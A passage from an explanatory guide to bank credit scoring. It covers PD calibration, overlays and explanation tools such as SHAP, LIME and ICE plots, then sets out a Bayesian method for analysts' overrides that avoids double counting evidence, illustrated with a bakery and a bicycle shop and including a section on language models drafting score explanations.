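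Even a model that ranks borrowers correctly needs calibration, because its PDs may all be too low. Banks told the EBA that they use machine learning mainly for ranking, and one respondent explained that ranking can rely on a shorter data history. The PDs used for capital, however, must reflect average one-year default rates over a long period.

The ECB expects that period to include at least the five most recent years and a representative mix of good and bad years. If defaults move with the economy, the share of bad years should be no smaller than over the past 20 years. Suppose two of the bank's eight years of data were bad, compared with eight of the past 20 years. Suppose also that 4% of borrowers in grade 5 defaulted in a typical good year and 6.5% in a bad one. The bank's own average is 4.6%, but with 40% bad years it would be 5.0% (0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 6.5%).

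The bank uses judgement to decide what makes a year bad. For a portfolio of bakeries and cafés, consumer spending and energy prices probably matter more than export orders. The ECB wants the bank to write down its criterion and use indicators that suit the borrowers, so that developers cannot simply drop the years that would raise the estimate.

Developers also need to know which data the model was trained on. A machine-learning model usually separates good and bad borrowers better in its training data than among new applicants. The ECB warns that a bank that uses the same loans to calibrate the grades may set PDs too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky. An analyst might then repeatedly make the same correction without knowing that the calibration is the cause.

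Banks add a margin of conservatism to their estimates to cover uncertainty and weaknesses in the data. Suppose the 5.0% comes from 2,000 observations of borrowers over a year. If defaults are independent, its standard error, which measures how much it might vary by chance, is about 0.5 percentage points. With 200 observations, it would be about 1.5 percentage points. If a bank added one standard error, a margin chosen here only for illustration, it would use 5.5% in the first case and 6.5% in the second.

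A bank that relies more on judgement because data are scarce should add a larger margin of conservatism to its estimates. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, an online reference page, takes this rule from the ECB's 2018 guide. People who override the ratings should know about the margin, because an analyst who worsens a borrower's grade just to be safe may be adding caution to an estimate that already includes it.

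### Working out an overlay

Suppose energy prices jump in March, but the bank's latest accounts for its bakeries end in December, so it applies an overlay. After an earlier jump of similar size, the default rate among bakeries rose from 4% to about 5%, so the bank multiplies every bakery's odds of default by 1.25. This adds 0.22, the natural logarithm of 1.25, to the log-odds.

| PD before | Odds before | Odds × 1.25 | PD after | Decision at the 8% cut-off |
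|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.031 | 0.039 | 3.7% | Still approve |
| 5.7% | 0.060 | 0.076 | 7.0% | Still approve |
| 7.0% | 0.075 | 0.094 | 8.6% | Now decline |
| 10.0% | 0.111 | 0.139 | 12.2% | Still decline |

With the overlay, the bakery that wants a second oven has a PD of 7.0% instead of 5.7%, and moves from grade 5 to grade 6. It still gets its loan, but the bank would now decline any bakery whose PD was above 6.5% before the overlay.

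A single multiplier assumes that the shock affects all bakeries in the same proportion. A baker with a fixed-price energy contract may not notice it for a year, while one with old electric ovens may be in trouble within weeks. If the bank records energy contracts, it can use two multipliers. If it does not, analysts may be tempted to override individual bakeries' scores in response to the same news, and would then have to account for what the overlay has already added.

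An overlay also needs an end date, because the model's inputs will eventually reflect the change that prompted it. Suppose the bakery's next accounts show higher energy bills and less cash, and the model raises the PD from 5.7% to 6.6% on its own. If the bank leaves the overlay in place, the PD becomes 8.1% and the bank turns the bakery away because it has counted the same cost increase twice. For capital requirements, the bank must also ask whether this shock is worse than the bad years already included in the long-run average.

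The bank will not be able to tell quickly from results whether the 1.25 multiplier was right. If 1,000 bakeries each have a PD of 5%, the bank expects 50 defaults without the shock and about 62 if the overlay is correct. Chance alone could easily move the number by seven in either direction. With 200 bakeries, the expected numbers would be 10 and about 12. For most sectors, the reasoning behind the multiplier deserves at least as much scrutiny as the first year's outcome.

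### A readable model or a complex one with explanations

All these judgements are easier to make and check when people can read the model directly. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) reports an AUC of about 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.775 for boosted trees on the Taiwanese credit card data. In 100 random pairs of one defaulter and one good payer, the trees would rank five or six more pairs correctly than logistic regression. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark of 41 methods, in which models that combine many predictors raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

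That difference is substantial for a large lender, and better ranking helps sound borrowers as well as the bank. But the Taiwanese accounts come from a single period, so they cannot show whether the advantage lasts when conditions change. The comparison also uses logistic regression as the readable model, and more accurate readable models now exist.

One of them is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its explanations as exact, because the contributions people see are the ones the model adds together. That paper and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) both describe its accuracy as comparable to that of leading boosted trees. An EBM can also include a few terms for pairs of inputs. For the bakery, it might show +0.5 for a late payment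 and −0.4 for a late payment combined with plenty of cash. A loan officer with the hospital letter could then see that the late payment had added only 0.1 in total.

Another approach adds a machine-learning correction to an ordinary scorecard. Kanziga and colleagues built such a hybrid, and it matched the accuracy of boosted trees on the Taiwanese data. They also measured the scorecard's share of each prediction. For example, a PD of 10% from the scorecard and a correction of −4.3 percentage points would give a share of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.043), or about 70%. Only 6.3% of the borrowers had a share of at least 90%, the paper's threshold for a fully interpretable prediction.

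Critics argue against relying on explanation tools because they approximate the model and can mislead. Koklev summarises the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin points to cases in which readable models matched opaque ones once their developers made good use of expert knowledge. Kanziga and colleagues add that small changes to the data or the sampling procedure can materially alter explanations.

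Defenders of complex models can reply that constraints remove many of these models' worst errors with little loss of performance. In the Taiwanese data, Koklev's constraints lowered the AUC by about 0.009, much less than the 0.056 that boosted trees gained over logistic regression in the other study. But the analyst learns from a constraint only that a late payment never lowers the PD. To avoid double counting, they need to know whether the late payment added 0.9 or 0.1.

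The EBA recommends avoiding complexity unless it significantly improves predictions. For the bakery's bank, a fair test would compare the boosted trees with both an EBM and the old scorecard, using loans made after the training period. If the trees predict only slightly better than the EBM, the EBM is the better choice for business loans, where analysts review many scores and need to know what each one contains. A large improvement would favour the trees, especially for small automated loans that few people review. Analysts would then depend on explanation tools to see how the model treated each borrower whose loan they do review.

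## Reading why the model gave this applicant this score

A bicycle shop asks the bakery's bank for €30,000 to buy stock for the spring. The bank's boosted trees give it a PD of 10.0%, above the cut-off of 8%, but the loan officer thinks the shop is safer than that. To judge whether the loan officer knows something the model hasn't taken into account, the analyst first has to find out how the model reached 10.0%. Explanation tools can help, but different tools explain different things, and an analyst who confuses them can make a bad override even when the explanation is accurate.

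### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a game among its players. A widely used method called SHAP applies it to predictive models. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the bank's model has only four inputs and the reference is one ordinary borrower.

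| Input | Reference firm | Bicycle shop | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the reference firm's score) | | | −3.0 (PD 4.7%) |
| Share of credit line in use | 40% | 85% | +0.8 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 1 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Length of customer relationship | 4 years | 9 years | −0.4 |
| Annual turnover | €450,000 | €600,000 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | −2.2 (PD 10.0%) |

A credit enquiry is a lender's request for a firm's credit report, usually because the firm has applied for a loan. The shop's four enquiries and its heavy use of its credit line together add 1.3 to the log-odds, while its long relationship with the bank and its higher turnover together subtract 0.5. The table shows that the model has already lowered the log-odds by 0.4 for the shop's nine years as a customer, so a loan officer who cites those years gives the analyst no new reason to override the score.

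The Shapley value of an input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, including the empty group. S contains |S| inputs, and the whole model has d. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference firm's. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value of input i is therefore the average change in the score when i switches from the reference firm's value to the applicant's, taken over every order in which the inputs could switch.

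In this model, turnover and the length of the relationship have the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so only the order of the remaining two matters:

| Order | Change from credit-line use | Change from enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-line use switches first | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Enquiries switch first | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The order of the inputs matters because heavy use of a credit line adds more risk when the firm is also looking for credit elsewhere. The number of groups of inputs doubles with each extra input. For a model with d inputs, an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) groups per input, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. With 30 inputs, that is over 500 million. General-purpose tools therefore try only a sample of groups, although a faster method exists for tree-based models. Most tools also average over many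 reference borrowers instead of using one.

The contributions show how the model calculated the score, but not what causes default. Firms short of cash may tend to approach several lenders. If so, an owner who stopped approaching lenders would get a better score without becoming any less likely to default.

An input with a small contribution may also have affected the score through another input. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model from 32,581 consumer loan applications and computed SHAP values for 100 applicants. A previous default ranked only 16th of 17 inputs, while the loan's internal grade, which already reflected the borrower's credit history, ranked second. An analyst who saw the default's small contribution might conclude that it had barely affected the score and worsen the rating for it, which would count the default twice.

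### Three other ways to examine the same score

Shapley values explain a gap between two scores. An analyst who is considering an override often needs to know something else:

| Tool | Question it answers | Answer for the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Which inputs account for the gap between this applicant and the reference? | Mainly credit-line use and enquiries |
| Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot | What would the score be if this one input were different? | With 40% credit-line use, the PD would be 3.9% |
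| LIME | Which inputs matter among applicants close to this one? | It depends on how close they must be |
| Counterfactual explanation | What small change would reverse the decision? | 75% credit-line use, or two enquiries |

To draw an ICE plot, the tool changes one input step by step, keeps the applicant's other inputs fixed and records the model's output each time. For the shop's credit line, the curve would pass through these points:

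| Credit-line use | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 3.6% | 3.9% | 5.2% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

This curve is the most useful of the four tools when the loan officer disputes a particular input. If the shop has just repaid half its credit line and now uses 40% of it, the analyst can read the revised PD off the curve. Each applicant has its own curve. For a firm that resembled the shop but had only one enquiry, the PD would rise from 2.9% at 40% use to 5.2% at 85%. A partial dependence plot, which averages the curves of many applicants, would hide the differences between them.

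LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a small scorecard that is valid only near one applicant. It generates many artificial applicants by altering the shop's inputs and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, weighting each artificial applicant by exp(−distance²/σ²) so that the closest ones count most. A larger σ makes the weight fall more slowly with distance. With a small σ, LIME would show that credit-line use hardly matters for the shop, because the curve is flat around 85%. With a larger σ, it would estimate that each extra ten percentage points add about 0.2 to the log-odds. Both results describe the model correctly, but over different ranges.

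A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby set of inputs that would lead to a different decision. With 75% credit-line use instead of 85%, or two enquiries instead of four, the shop's PD would be 7.6% and the bank would approve the loan. The analyst can then see which facts are worth checking. If two of the enquiries are duplicates in the credit bureau's records, correcting them reverses the decision. But a counterfactual may also include changes that nobody could make or verify, such as a customer relationship that began six years earlier.

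Banks appear to favour Shapley values. In the EBA's consultation on machine learning for capital models, they accounted for 40% of the measures for explaining models. Better documentation accounted for 28%, graphical tools for 20% and sensitivity analysis, which tests how the output responds to changed inputs, for 8%. The EBA describes these figures as percentages of its 14 respondents, but 40% of 14 is not a whole number. The figures would fit 25 answers, of which ten named Shapley values. They are weak evidence of how common each tool is, because eight of the 14 responses came from associations. They also don't measure whether any tool improves anyone's decisions.

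### Inputs that overlap

Suppose the developers add a fifth input, the number of days each month on which the shop's account is close to its limit. This number rises and falls almost exactly with credit-line use. Each split in a tree needs only one of the two inputs, and a random setting in training may determine which one it uses. One version of the model might give credit-line use a contribution of +0.7 and days near the limit +0.1, while a retrained version gives them +0.1 and +0.7. The shop's PD would be the same both times. An analyst looking at the first version might think the model had given too little weight to the days near the limit and raise the PD to account for them.

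Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can avoid this problem entirely. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They illustrate this with a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income each come out as the top driver in about half of 20 retrained versions. Their results concern an input's average importance across many applicants. The cause is the same for one applicant's explanation, but the results do not give its error rate.

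One proposed remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models. This reduced reversals to below 1%, and it reports closely related inputs as tied. The average helps a developer who wants to know which inputs matter in general. It is less suitable for an analyst considering an override, who has to know how the model in use reached this applicant's score.

Grouping related inputs is simpler. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a borrower's credit limit, balance and percentage used as a single block, since any two of them determine the third. For the shop, a group for "pressure on the credit line" would contribute +0.8 under both versions of the model.

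Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish an input's contribution to the score from the information it adds beyond the rest of the record. In their example, applicants with otherwise identical records have a 10% chance of default, and learning how one of them uses credit raises that applicant's chance to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the new information adds 0.81 to the log-odds. If a record contains the same late payment twice, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, but Shapley values may still assign each copy half of a large effect. A large contribution therefore doesn't prove that an input added information the others lacked.

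Overlap also causes a problem when the tool fills in reference values. Interventional Shapley values replace each input independently of the others, so the tool may run the model on a firm that uses 85% of its credit line but has never been close to its limit, which is nearly impossible. Conditional Shapley values use only replacements that tend to occur alongside the applicant's other inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the two versions agree only if all the inputs are independent. It recommends the interventional version for finding faults in a model and the conditional version for measuring how informative an input is. An analyst who wants to know how the model scored this application needs the interventional version, but should distrust results that depend on nearly impossible firms. The bank should record which version its software uses.

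### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The reference firm in the first table was an ordinary borrower with a PD of 4.7%. The analyst may be more interested in why the shop missed the cut-off, in which case a firm that only just met it is a better comparison. Suppose that firm also uses 85% of its credit line, but has one enquiry and has been a customer for five years:

| Input | Compared with an ordinary firm | Compared with a firm that just passed |
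|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 (PD 4.7%) | −2.5 (PD 7.6%) |
| Credit-line use | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Recent enquiries | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Customer relationship | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Turnover | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | −2.2 (PD 10.0%) | −2.2 (PD 10.0%) |

The shop's largest problem is no longer in the explanation, although neither the shop nor the model has changed. The same thing happened in a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov. Their applicant had recently been seriously late with a payment and was using 53% of the available credit. In a comparison with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the late payment was the main factor. When the comparison was limited to those with more similar payment histories, whose average credit use was only 27%, the applicant's credit use became the main factor.

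No reference is neutral, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that zero, the mean and the median can each lead to a substantially different explanation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal should compare the applicant with someone close to the approval threshold. They examined a method for selecting such reasons, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which allows this comparison, but its published illustration used a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Someone near the threshold is also a sensible default for overrides when the dispute is about approval. If the dispute is about the size of the PD, and so about the interest rate, an ordinary borrower is a more informative reference.

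When a tool draws its reference borrowers at random, its explanation can change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each applicant, drawing 100 reference borrowers each time. For one kind of neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the most important input differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs on the same applicant and model. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the most important input stayed the same in about 96% of runs, and retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the tool. Explanations could be unstable even for very confident predictions.

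Hwang and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the random sample with a compact summary of the data. Its results varied much less, but its top three inputs often differed substantially from those obtained with the full dataset. A consistent explanation may therefore still depend heavily on the data used for comparison. Repeating the random version is practical for the few loans that analysts review. Explaining 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds each, so five runs for the bicycle shop would take under a minute. If the top inputs keep changing order between runs, the analyst should treat them as equally important.

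Explanations also depend on how the inputs are coded. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that replacing exact ages with broad bands can make age look less important. A reviewer who compares explanations from two models should check that both receive the same inputs in the same form.

### Inputs that act together

If an analyst learns that the shop's true credit-line use is 40%, rerunning the model with that figure gives a PD of 3.9%. Subtracting the Shapley table's +0.8 for credit-line use instead gives 4.7%, which is too high. Credit-line use adds 1.0 for a firm with four enquiries, like this shop, but the Shapley value averages that with the 0.6 it adds for a firm with one enquiry.

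An analyst can make the opposite mistake when two inputs are wrong. Correcting the credit line alone lowers the log-odds by 1.0, and correcting the enquiries alone lowers them by 0.7. An analyst who added these would subtract 1.7 and get a PD of 2.0%. Correcting both inputs and running the model once lowers the log-odds by 1.3, which gives a PD of 2.9%. The separate figures each include the 0.4 that arises only when both problems are present, so adding them counts it twice.

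Interactions between inputs can also hide the one that matters most. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant for whom a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a list of the two main reasons would name the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the credit use was a data error, nobody reading the list would have a reason to check it.

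Changing one input at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model adds 1.2 if a firm uses more than 75% of its credit line or has more than three enquiries, or both. The shop meets both conditions, so correcting only one input doesn't change the score, and separate ICE plots would make both inputs look irrelevant. Shapley values would give each input 0.6. An analyst should therefore use the Shapley table to find inputs worth examining, then rerun the model with the disputed values changed, first one at a time and then together.

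### When two tools disagree

Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on their consumer loan model. The tools shared eight of their ten most important inputs but agreed only weakly on their order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43, which could easily happen by chance with eight inputs. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it 11th. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports a similar gap on the German Credit data, where LIME shared six top inputs with several versions of SHAP.

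These comparisons rank inputs across many applicants, and Pratama and Tseng used 100 applicants for SHAP but only 50 for LIME. We should also expect some disagreement because the tools measure different things, as the flat part of the bicycle shop's curve showed. Pratama and Tseng first averaged the two sets of results, hoping for a more reliable ranking. They later concluded that averaging two conflicting rankings did not produce a consensus, and that reporting the inputs without ranking them would be more defensible.

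They also found that the direction of an effect often varied. Applicants' income moved the score in its more common direction in only 53% of the explanations. Part of this variation may come from a real interaction between income and loan size, since the same income can be ample for a small loan and inadequate for a large one. An analyst should therefore not assume that income counts against this applicant just because it counted against the last.

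Researchers have conflicting ways of measuring which tool is more faithful to the model. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first test changes the inputs and checks whether the explanation predicts the change in the score. The second keeps only the inputs the explanation named as important and checks whether the score stays about the same. The third removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls.

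For an override, the first test is the closest to what the analyst needs, and the bank can often run it directly. If SHAP and LIME disagree about the shop's enquiries, the analyst can change the number of enquiries and see how the score changes. This doesn't show how much of the original 10.0% to attribute to the enquiries, but the analyst rarely needs to know that. The test is harder to apply when there is no obvious alternative value to try, such as when a loan officer has a general doubt about how the model treats seasonal firms.

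### When a language model writes the explanation

Many loan officers would find a table of log-odds hard to use, so a bank may ask a language model to turn it into a few sentences. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models do this. Each model wrote an explanation for each of 100 refused applicants in the German Credit data, using the applicant's details and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. The researchers checked whether the explanation gave the right direction for each input's effect. They repeated the test on three datasets from education and employment.

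| Language model | Correct direction, German Credit | Correct direction, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

The weaker models made mistakes that would be hard to notice. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a favourable input as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for instance, having no current account counted in an applicant's favour, although most readers would expect the opposite. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. It also tended to name the current account as the main factor whatever the SHAP values were, so it identified the true main factor for 90% of men but only 65% of women.

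Stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, and they may well do better. But a single reversed sign can lead to a bad override. Suppose the text about the bicycle shop lists its nine years as a customer among the reasons for refusal. The analyst knows that a long relationship is a good sign and subtracts 0.4 from the score to correct the apparent error. The PD falls from 10.0% to 6.9% and the bank approves the loan, although the scoring model had already subtracted 0.4 for the same fact.

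Careful instructions do not reliably prevent this. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model only the main factors and told it to refer to them without adding numbers or jargon. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000, and the credit model put the chance of default at 94%. The explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for the loan, all of which had lowered the estimated risk. It did not mention the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. One case cannot show how often such failures occur, but it shows that a fluent, plausible explanation can be mostly wrong.

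Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the text mentions only the factors supplied, gives each the correct direction, and includes the largest. If a check fails, the bank can use a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar system, which compares the rank, sign and value of each input with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. The checks can fail too, because another language model usually has to extract the claims from the text. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, the extraction was fully correct for 94 of 100 sampled explanations. For a standard override form, the template alone may be better, since it cannot reverse a sign that is correct in the table.

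A language model's explanation of a credit score depends heavily on whether it receives the SHAP values. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, gave three language models a ranked SHAP list of inputs for LendingClub loans and asked them to reproduce it. The models did so perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. The researchers then withheld the list, supplied the applicant's details, the predicted PD and the loan's actual outcome, and asked for the four most important of 24 inputs. For a boosted-tree model, the answers shared between 10% and 23% of their inputs with the SHAP list; random guessing would give about 17%. Adding two worked examples raised the range to between 20% and 38%. A loan officer who pastes an application into a chatbot and asks why the credit model refused it will therefore get a guess based on general ideas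 about credit.

A bank may also use a language model to draft a whole credit memo, the document that sets out the case for or against a loan. Long documents contain many claims, so even if few claims are wrong, a large share of documents can contain an error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 memos against official company filings. The filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. At an average of 54 claims per memo, randomly scattered errors would have affected about half or more of the memos, so the errors must have clustered in certain memos.

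These were investment memos about companies with official filings, and a small firm's credit file has fewer documents to check against. There is also less evidence on credit reports. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested a system on five small and medium-sized firms and found that its automatic evaluator was less sensitive to invented content than financial experts were. If a drafted memo says that the bicycle shop has repaid its credit line, the analyst should find the repayment in the bank statement before changing the 85%.

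## Deciding whether the score already contains what you know

The bicycle shop's bank statement shows no repayment of its credit line, so the 85% is correct and the PD stays at 10.0%, above the cut-off of 8%. But the loan officer has found out that the shop borrowed so heavily because the town council paid three months late for 40 bicycles, and the shop drew on its credit line to pay suppliers while it waited. The council has since paid, and the owner is keeping the money in the current account for a deposit on the spring stock. A payment notice from the council confirms the story.

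The news is relevant and favourable. Whether it justifies approving the loan depends on how much of it the score already reflects.

### How far a new fact should move the odds

Imagine 1,000 firms with the same model inputs as the shop. At a PD of 10%, 100 will default and 900 will repay. Suppose 12 of the 100 defaulters and 180 of the 900 good payers borrowed heavily because a public customer was late to pay but has now paid. If the analyst learns that the shop is one of these 192 firms, its PD is 12 / 192, or 6.25%.

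The same calculation is simpler in odds. The likelihood ratio of a fact is the share of defaulters for whom it is true, divided by the share of good payers for whom it is true. Here it is 0.12 / 0.20, or 0.6. The rule for an override is then:

new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the new fact, given everything the model already used

Multiplying the shop's odds of 0.111 by 0.6 gives 0.067, which is again a PD of 6.2%. On the log-odds scale, the override adds the natural logarithm of 0.6, or −0.5.

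The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let D stand for default, R for repayment, x for all the inputs the model used and e for the new fact:

P(D | x, e) = P(e | D, x) × P(D | x) / P(e | x)

P(R | x, e) = P(e | R, x) × P(R | x) / P(e | x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(e | x), which appears in both. The left side becomes the new odds, and the right side becomes the likelihood ratio times the model's odds. *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data*, a medical statistics paper, derives a simpler version without x, which starts from how common the event is in the whole population. An override needs the x because it restricts the comparison to firms that the model cannot tell apart from this one, which prevents double counting.

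Suppose the bank instead uses a richer model that also tracks the current account balance. This model put the shop's PD at 13.6% before the council paid its bill and 10.0% afterwards. The right comparison is now with other firms whose balances have also recovered. Stories like the shop's are more common among these firms, and might apply to 34 of every 100 defaulters and 40 of every 100 good payers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85.

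| | Model without the account balance | Model with the account balance |
|---|---|---|
| Model's PD | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Model's odds | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Likelihood ratio of the news | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| New odds | 0.067 | 0.094 |
| New PD | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Decision at the 8% cut-off | Approve | Decline |

The news still helps a little in the second case, because the balance shows that money came in but not that the delay was the council's fault. An analyst who used 0.6 with the richer model would count the recovery twice and approve a loan that the evidence doesn't support.

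You can multiply the ratios for several facts, as long as each ratio takes the earlier facts into account. The recovery multiplied the odds by 0.71 and the rest of the story multiplied them by 0.85, for a combined factor of 0.6. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the order of the facts can change the share credited to each one but not the total.

### Putting a number on the ratio

Both ratios are illustrative, and no lender will have 1,000 identical bicycle shops from which to measure them. But the analyst seldom needs an exact figure. A cut-off of 8% corresponds to odds of 0.087, so the shop passes if the ratio is below 0.78. The analyst only has to decide whether such a story is at least 22% less common among defaulters than among good payers with the same record.

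Analysts who have no data can estimate the two shares separately and compare their answers with a colleague's. They should judge the evidence in the form in which the bank received it, because the council's payment notice is stronger evidence than the owner's word. If the officer had only the owner's word, some firms without a late-paying customer would also claim to have one. Suppose that is true of 10 in every 100 good payers and 20 in every 100 defaulters, who have more need of an excuse. The shares become 30% of good payers and 32% of defaulters, the ratio rises to about 1.07, and the claim no longer helps the shop.

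A bank that records its reasons for overriding can eventually estimate the likelihood ratio from outcomes. The simplest way is a logistic regression with two inputs, the model's log-odds and a yes-or-no field for the new fact. For a firm to which the fact applies, the regression gives the new log-odds, and subtracting the model's log-odds leaves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The fact's coefficient alone would overstate the effect, because it compares firms to which the fact applies with firms to which it doesn't. For the shop's story, the coefficient would give a factor of 0.55 instead of 0.6. Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, compared this method with more elaborate ones in medicine. They added a new marker to a risk calculator for prostate cancer, using between 108 and 446 patients from one site, and tested the result at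 four others.

On average, every method raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 or 0.74. The methods differed more in their calibration slope, which measures whether predicted probabilities are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Modelling the likelihood ratio in full took ten parameters and gave an average slope of 0.61. The simple regression took three and averaged 0.96, although its slope ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 depending on the site. The regression is also limited for overrides because it compares firms with the same score, not the same inputs, so its result is an average that may not suit the shop.

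Small samples make the ratio very uncertain. Even the 1,000 imaginary firms, with 12 defaults among those that had the story, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 1.04, so the bank couldn't tell whether the ratio is below 0.78. Nieboer and colleagues advise using few parameters or shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards no effect. If the bank halved the effect in log-odds, the ratio would be 0.77 instead of 0.6 and the shop's PD would be 7.9%, which only just passes.

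### The habit of counting shared evidence twice

Suppose three facts each add 0.4 to a firm's log-odds. The loan officer knows the first and second, and the model uses the second and third. The officer's facts add 0.8 and so do the model's, but together they add 1.2, not 1.6, because both include the second fact. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the mistake of adding such totals as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who counts a test result twice because they don't realise that an AI recommendation already takes it into account.

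Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out the best correction for a person who sees only the two totals. If the two sources are equally informative and share half their evidence, the person should multiply each total by two-thirds, which gives 1.07 here. An analyst who knows what the score contains, and so can see which fact is shared, can do better by counting that fact once, which gives 1.2.

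Their model also implies that a more capable AI can make someone less accurate if that person gives it full weight and already holds more than half of its evidence, because there is more evidence to double count. Some distrust of the AI can protect against this. The accompanying data do not show how often people double count. In an experiment, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. They gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but their evidence overlapped too little with the AI's to show clearly whether they noticed the overlap.

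Radiology provides better evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history, which the AI didn't use, improved their assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best-fitting explanation was that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same X-rays.

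Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Unlike the radiologists they tested, credit analysts can consult an explanation of the score. But an analyst who reads the same accounts as the model and then forms a general impression of the firm is in much the same position as those radiologists.

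### Broken legs, real and imagined

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what became the standard example of when to overrule a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would keep to the 90%, even if the formula had been right for years. The injury is easy to verify, too rare to have been included in the formula, and almost certain to keep the professor at home. If a broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay at home as among those who go out, the chance falls from 90% to 0.9%.

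Meehl also warned that people allowed to override a formula tend to see too many "broken legs", or decisive facts that the formula lacks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants have such a fact. An analyst recognises 18 of them but also wrongly sees one in 10% of the other 980. The analyst then makes 116 overrides, of which 98 are mistaken, and so can make the scores worse despite catching 90% of the real exceptions.

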